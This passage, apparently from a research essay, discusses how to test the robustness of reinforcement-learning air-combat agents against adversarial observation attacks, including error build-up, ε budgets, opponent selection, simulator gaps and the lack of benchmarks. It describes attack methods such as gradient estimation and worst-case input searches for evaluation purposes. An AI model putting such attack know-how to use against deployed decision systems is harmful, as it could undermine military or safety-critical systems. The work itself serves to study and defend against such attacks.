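The factor c describes what happens to an existing deviation by the next decision. The table shows the total deviation after 600 decisions.

| c | Meaning | Deviation after 600 decisions |
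|---|---|---|
| 0 | each decision stands alone, as with separate pictures | e |
| 0.9 | the agent corrects a tenth of the deviation each time | 10e |
| 1 | deviations persist | 600e |
| 1.01 | deviations grow by 1% each time | about 39,000e |

In a real fight, c would vary, and the fight would end long before a deviation became that large. But c could exceed 1 for a while in a close turning fight, because an aircraft that falls slightly behind gives its opponent a better position and so falls further behind. Two agents with the same error rate per decision can therefore have very different win rates, so the tester has to run whole fights to compare them.

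Some researchers have tried to measure this build-up directly. *ACE*, Greco's thesis on air-combat simulation at the Polytechnic University of Milan, describes a method by Wang and others that calculates a "tube" containing every path an aircraft could follow under disturbances of limited size. A narrower tube means a more robust manoeuvre, though usually a more cautious one. The method requires the opponent's future positions, which is a serious limitation because the opponent reacts to what the aircraft does.

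*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a comparison in which "constant" attacks reduced agents' performance more than attacks computed frame by frame, perhaps because constant errors do not cancel out.

### One ε for many quantities

An ε of 8 steps out of 255 means the same for every colour value in a photograph, and a person can check that the altered picture still looks the same. This measure works less well for radar images. Sun and colleagues note that people find them harder to interpret than photographs, so larger changes go unnoticed.

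For an agent's list of distances, speeds and angles, ε depends on how the designers scaled each quantity, and nobody can judge by eye whether a change is small. The values also have to agree with each other. Suppose an agent observes its distance to the opponent and their closing speed ten times a second. If an attack shortens the reported distance by 100 metres between two observations, the reported distances imply a closing speed of more than 1,000 metres a second, which contradicts a reported closing speed of 300. The 2026 study of safe multi-agent learning clips altered observations to their valid range where one exists, but this would not prevent the contradiction, because each value is plausible by itself.

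The tester also needs to know whether the task is still possible under attack. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that attacks that are too strong can make a task effectively unsolvable, while training against attacks that are too weak does not make an agent robust. A photograph altered by 8 steps is still recognisable, so a perfect classifier could score 100%. If an opponent's reported heading may be wrong by 36 degrees, as in Kong and colleagues' tests, perhaps no pilot or program could win every fight. A fall in win rate would then reflect both the agent's weakness and the difficulty of the task. A second agent, trained under the same attack, would give some idea of what is achievable.

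### A test set that the players create

Different image classifiers can be tested on the same pictures, but the situations an agent faces depend on its own actions, its opponent and any attack. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, pointed out that reinforcement learning has no fixed set of training examples, because the agent collects them as it learns. They suggested that some learning algorithms might therefore produce policies that are more resistant to attack. In their tests on four Atari games, agents trained with DQN seemed easier to attack than those trained with two other algorithms.

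Two agents tested from identical positions soon face different situations, so how often an attack changes each agent's actions depends partly on the situations it reached. Fixing the starting positions and random seeds only partly solves this problem.

An opponent can also steer the fight towards situations that the agent handles badly. Greco lists opponent selection as a source of bias, because results often depend strongly on the choice of opponents. Replacing win rates with one overall rating does not remove the problem. The Elo system predicts the result of a game from the difference between two ratings. Suppose agent A beats B in 70% of games, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. All three get the same rating, so Elo predicts 50% for every pairing and is wrong by 20 percentage points each time.

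Yin and colleagues call this a serious limitation for wargames, and add that Elo scores depend on the order of the games and the choice of reference agents. A multidimensional version of Elo predicts circular results better but has the same other weaknesses. Their institute has also asked experts and players to rate AlphaWar and the top-ranked human in a test competition on use of weapons and terrain, coordination, strategy and reaction speed. Such ratings may reveal flaws that don't show up in a win rate, but Yin and colleagues note that nobody has yet systematically matched the ratings to the abilities a commander needs.

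### From the simulator to the aircraft

Image classifiers can be tested on real photographs, but air-combat agents fight in simulators that only approximate real combat. Pierron and Lahire point out that military radar performance is usually classified, so open research cannot reproduce it faithfully. Greco adds that many simulators simplify aerodynamics, control-surface limits or equipment failures, and an agent may learn to exploit these simplifications. Training in detailed commercial simulators would reduce the problem, but it takes so much computing that researchers have to use fewer opponents and run fewer repeat experiments.

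Greco's experiments give some idea of the difficulty. He first trained agents in simplified environments, where they learned reliably if he designed the rewards and episodes carefully. He then used JSBSim, an open flight-dynamics program, to fully model how an aircraft moves and rotates. There, the agents were more sensitive to initialisation and reward details, and they oscillated or flew poorly more often. Moving from simulation to a real aircraft would be a further step. Kong and colleagues' simulator, which treats each aircraft as a point, is at the simple end of this range.

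Errors in a simulator can make an agent look weaker or stronger than it is. An attack found in simulation may rely on a flaw in the simulator and fail against a real aircraft. An agent may also withstand every simulated attack but fail in flight because of something the simulator leaves out, such as sensor delay.

Pan and colleagues suggest a partial remedy with an attack that changes the physical properties of the environment rather than the agent's observations. An air-combat tester could similarly vary drag, engine thrust and sensor delay within the range engineers consider possible, then report the worst result. This would cover only the uncertainties somebody thought to vary. The team also tested an observation attack outside the simulator, using a printed pattern to mislead a toy robot navigating by camera. The attack worked despite printing errors and changes in viewing angle, but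 an equivalent check for a fighter would require flight tests.

### What a failed attack proves

Let W(ν) be an agent's win rate against attack ν. The worst-case win rate is the lowest value over all permitted attacks, so for any particular attack ν₁,

min over all permitted ν of W(ν) ≤ W(ν₁)

Sampling error aside, every empirical test gives only an upper bound on worst-case performance. If an agent wins 75% of its fights under attack, its worst-case win rate could be anywhere from zero to 75%. Testing more attacks can lower the bound but cannot show that it has reached the true value.

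Image tests have the same problem. Sun and colleagues describe a network that classifies satellite radar images of ships into four types. With changes of up to 16 grey levels, it labelled 54 of 86 test images correctly under FGSM (62.79%) and 25 under PGD (29.07%). At least 29 of the images that withstood FGSM were therefore vulnerable to a change within the same limit, and a tester who used only FGSM would have counted them as safe. The remaining 25 may not be safe either, since Sun and colleagues acknowledge that existing attacks do not find the most damaging change.

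Combined attacks are harder to test on agents than on image classifiers. A tester can run several attacks on each image and count the classifier as robust on that image only if it withstands them all. In a fight, each attack leads to different situations, so an attacker who switches methods partway through may do more damage than either method would alone. An agent's lowest win rate against a set of separate attacks can therefore overstate its robustness to the same attacks used together.

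A failed attack is stronger evidence that an agent is robust if the same attack would usually defeat a fragile agent. Suppose half of all agents are robust. If a weak attack defeats only 20% of the fragile ones, an agent that withstands it has a 56% chance of being robust, up only slightly from 50% before the test. If a strong attack defeats 95% of them, the chance rises to 95%. Random noise is usually a weak attack.

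*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that earlier methods for training robust agents did not hold up against stronger attacks. A good result can also go out of date. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that their test with adversarial opponents offers no formal guarantee, but note that it gets stronger as reinforcement-learning algorithms improve. An agent that passed this test in 2020 would therefore have to be tested again with newer algorithms.

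### Where agents are easier to test

Some of the contrast comes from an idealised view of how image classifiers are tested. When researchers retested published defences with AutoAttack, the set of attacks used for RobustBench's figure of 59.53%, almost all did worse than their designers had reported. Gleave and colleagues cite critics who argue that real attackers need not keep their changes small, and that small pixel changes are only a convenient approximation of the true worst case.

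Sun and colleagues altered a single pixel at the same position in a photograph and a radar image of the same place, choosing a different change for each. Accuracy fell from 92.36% to 30.98% on the photographs and from 81.24% to 42.07% on the radar images. The test shows that two sensors can fail together, but the attack is unrealistic because it would be hard to place an object on the ground that caused exactly the right change in both images.

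Decision agents are easier to test in some ways. Most air-combat agents receive few inputs. One of Pan and colleagues' methods estimates a gradient without access to the network's internals by nudging each input up and down and recording the change in output, which takes two queries per input. That is 28 queries for Kong and colleagues' agent, which has 14 inputs, and 301,056 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, which has 150,528 inputs.

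With 14 inputs, a tester can also try all 16,384 combinations in which each input is wrong by the full ε in either direction. A small network can process them all almost instantly. This finds the worst error for one decision if the network is close to linear within these error limits. It does not find the worst sequence of errors for a whole fight, because a fight of 600 decisions has 16,384⁶⁰⁰ such sequences.

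A simulated fight also has a clear final outcome, even if the value of each action is unclear, and a tester can run as many fights as computing time allows. The ship classifier's accuracy of 62.79% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and reducing that margin would require more labelled radar images. A tester could run 10,000 fights and measure an agent's win rate with a margin of about one point.

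Only certified bounds guarantee a minimum level of worst-case performance. Sun and colleagues note that certifying classifiers with high-dimensional inputs takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually certify only particular kinds of classifier. Agents with a few dozen inputs are better suited to certification, but the certificate applies only to the simulated aircraft.

### Difficulties of principle and missing benchmarks

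*RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library and benchmark, attempts to give reinforcement learning a common test. It describes evaluation in the field as fragmented, with no widely adopted equivalent of RobustBench. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use a learned model of their environment, warns that apparent robustness can depend strongly on the test procedure. Both are too recent to have become standards, and neither is specific to air combat.

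The situation in air combat is worse. Only six of the 22 studies in Pierron and Lahire's comparison published their code. Four studies list the closed WUKONG simulator, so outsiders cannot repeat their experiments or attack their agents. Greco also finds that researchers use different aircraft and often leave out reward and test-script details that others would need.

Wargame researchers in China are better able to compare their agents' playing strength because they can test against common opponents. Yin and colleagues describe an open platform at the Institute of Automation where agents can play each other and humans, and annual competitions since 2017 with dozens of teams, sometimes more than a hundred. CICC's standard interfaces would make it fairly easy to add robustness tests.

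| Difficulty | What a shared benchmark could settle | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of ε | common scaling, and error limits based on published sensor data | the accuracy of classified sensors |
| Choice of opponents | a common pool, and a set amount of training for new adversaries | the best possible opponent is unknown |
| Simulator | the same aircraft, sensors and starting positions for everyone | the difference from a real aircraft |
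| Weak attacks | a minimum set of attacks and number of fights | results are still only upper bounds |
| Errors that build up | whole fights instead of single decisions | the number of possible sequences is too large to search |

The adaptive opponent and the feedback between decisions are difficulties inherent in the task, and better organisation would not remove them. The upper-bound problem is also inherent, but image classifiers share it, and their testers have still agreed on a useful common test. Much of the present confusion in air combat research arises because research groups choose their own aircraft, opponents, noise and number of fights.

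If a benchmark used a fixed pool of opponents, developers would train their agents to beat that pool. A better benchmark would train a new adversary against each submitted agent for a set number of steps. The extra training should be modest, since such adversaries needed far less training than their victims in the robot experiments. Eight of the 22 air-combat studies already use JSBSim, so a common test could start from that flight model. Its designers would still have to agree on a sensor model and an attack budget.
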